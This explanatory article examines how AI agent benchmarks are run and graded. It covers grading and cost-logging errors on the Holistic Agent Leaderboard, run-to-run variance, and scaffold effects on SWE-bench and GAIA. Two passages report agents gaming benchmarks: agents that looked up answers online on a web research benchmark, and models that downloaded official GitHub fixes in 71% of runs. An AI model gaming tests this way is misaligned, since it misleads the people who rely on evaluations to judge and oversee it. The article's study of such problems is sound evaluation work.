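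The study used one scaffold per benchmark, so its scores describe particular combinations of model and scaffold. Its τ-bench results also cover only 26 airline tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Small differences in τ-bench scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere had already built shared software for this kind of testing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which runs any agent on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. To connect a scaffold, a developer only has to write a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The program runs the tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, records every model call and calculates the cost. The team used it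 for 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total.

They also had language models search the logs for specific behavior and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases on a web research benchmark, an agent had found the answers online instead of solving the task. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which lowers the score no more than declining to answer. In about 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the model may not have caused some of these failures. They found from the logs that a scaffold for τ-bench included real test tasks in its worked examples, and they withdrew its results.

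In the leaderboard's best-known result, Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning-effort settings for o4-mini and three Claude models from 2025. The higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 cases include ties.

The result is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. If it had no effect and there were no ties, at least 21 such cases would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The result does show that extra reasoning did not reliably improve these agents. For Claude, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the comparison is little evidence about current models that reason at much greater length.

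The leaderboard also compared scaffolds. On one web benchmark, Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. A general-purpose scaffold usually did worse than scaffolds built for a particular benchmark. It scored lower in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs, though it was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

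### An audit of the grading

The general-purpose scaffold also seemed to do badly on τ-bench's airline tasks. Across nine models, it trailed a scaffold built for τ-bench by 13 percentage points on the 41 tasks that involve the database. Liu traced this gap to the grading in an audit published in November 2026, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. Liu recalculated the results from the leaderboard's public logs without rerunning any agents.

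τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and exited before the customer could reply. The grader then never ran, and the program stored a score of zero. It had graded 98% of the conversations with the purpose-built scaffold but only 51% of those with the general one.

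Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the same environment and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations. The general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the overall gap closed to a tie. These are the results by model:

| Model | Purpose-built scaffold, regraded (%) | General scaffold, published (%) | General scaffold, regraded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 37 | 50 |
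| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 10 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |

The general scaffold still scores lower for seven of the nine models, mostly by one to three points. With 40 to 82 conversations per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

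Most of the correction comes from tasks that require only looking something up. An agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged, so it could pass some of them by doing very little. The same rule applies to both scaffolds, so the comparison is fair even if the rule is lenient. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general scaffold's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. These extra passes were real successes, because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed conversations.

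Liu found two further errors on the leaderboard. The logging software often recorded the same model call twice, once for an outer function and once for the inner function it called, and the cost calculation added both. The reported cost was double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99. Because the doubling affected only some runs, it distorted comparisons of the agents' value for money.

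The other error put the grader's actions into the agents' records. To find out what the database should look like, the grader carries out the correct actions in the agent's environment, so they are added to the agent's list of actions. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools at all, yet the record contains the complete correct solution. Anyone who trained a model on these records, or used them to study how agents fail, would be working partly with the grader's actions.

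Liu reported all three problems in early September 2026. Within five weeks, the leaderboard's maintainers had reproduced them and added warnings to the website, including a note that the general scaffold's airline scores are a lower bound, but they did not correct the published numbers or the archived records. The audit covers only the airline grading, so it doesn't show whether the general scaffold's losses on papers and software bugs are accurate.

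An update to the grading program can also change a ranking. Liu regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with newer versions of the benchmark's software. A correct and publicly announced fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A bug in the same release made the program rebuild the test environment without some of its tools, which lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points. Neither the fix nor the bug produced an error that would stop the program.

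### The same model in different scaffolds

Even with perfect grading, a gap between two scaffolds could be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same agent attempts the same problems repeatedly. The study used 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, with three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. Setting the model to choose its most likely output did not remove the variation.

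Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used the variation between identical runs as a baseline for judging the effect of changing the scaffold or the model. They ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the tests unchanged. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench problems, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

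No scaffold was best overall. On the 45 hard problems, each of the three scaffolds scored highest with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied for first with the remaining model. On 445 other problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.2). Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, so Claude Code's more elaborate tools seem to have added little to success on these tasks.

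Some combinations of model and framework did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two frameworks, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems but by less than two on the larger set. Cost varied more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without solving detectably more problems.

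Starace (2026) found larger effects in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested five models on 139 GAIA questions with three scaffolds. Starace published the hypotheses in advance. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. The second had the model write a full plan and then carry it out in a fresh context. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, using the same model for all three roles.

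On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points lower with ReAct, the worst scaffold, than with the best one. That figure excludes runs affected by a software bug, most of which used the other two scaffolds. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only six points on the same questions. On the easier questions, ReAct was the best scaffold for Opus.

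The scaffolds had different tools, so the 28-point difference does not measure the value of planning. ReAct used a web browser, while the other two shared a web search tool and a text editor. Much of the work in GAIA is finding information, so the tools could explain a large part of the difference. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so a scaffold that makes the model plan may have prompted planning that the model would normally do by itself.

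This may be why Starace's gaps are so much larger than Liu and Han's. In coding, a shell gives every scaffold nearly the same actions, and most of the models in that study could reason before acting. The studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't show which of these factors matters most.

### What a fair comparison requires

A tester comparing complete products, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, should leave each with its own tools and prompts. If the aim is to test a single design choice, such as code actions against JSON calls or planning against a ReAct loop, both agents need the same tools with equally good descriptions. Otherwise, a difference in performance may come from a better search tool rather than the design choice.

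Both kinds of comparison need the same model version, reasoning setting, reply length limit, tasks, starting conditions and internet access. In early tests by Liu and Han with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their runs, so the researchers discarded those runs and disconnected the agents from the internet.

Each scaffold must also be properly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. As with search methods, both agents should have the same budget and feedback on their attempts. A limit on tokens or money is fairer than a limit on turns, since one script can do the work of many single calls.

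OpenCode's results show that testing one model isn't enough to support a general claim about scaffolds. A model may also perform better with the scaffold it was trained with. In another study that Liu and Han cite, models trained on runs from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower with a different one.

The number of tasks and runs decides how small a difference the test can detect. If two scaffolds have different outcomes on a fraction $d$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is roughly

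$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With $d = 0.13$, this is 5.4 percentage points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. Repeating the runs reduces the part of the error that comes from chance within each run, but halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) analyzed repeated runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

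A single run can be misleading. In one test by Liu and Han with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. When they repeated the test, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have counted as statistically significant based on that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

The published results should therefore include the outcome of every run on every task, so that readers can calculate the average, pass^k and a confidence interval for the difference between scaffolds. Two scaffolds that both average 50% could differ as much as agents A and B. The results should also include the cost per solved task and the number of runs that hit a time or length limit.

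Liu recommends that a leaderboard give the share of runs that the grader scored and list the rest as ungraded. It should also count each model call once, mark whether the agent or the grader took each recorded action, and name the version of the grading program. These additions would have exposed the errors in the audit. For example, "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers not to draw conclusions about the general scaffold.

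Even a fair result can go out of date quickly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and evidence for the exact system in operation. If a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the affected parts need new tests. Someone choosing between two scaffolds may learn more from a small trial on their own tasks, with several runs of each, than from an old leaderboard score.
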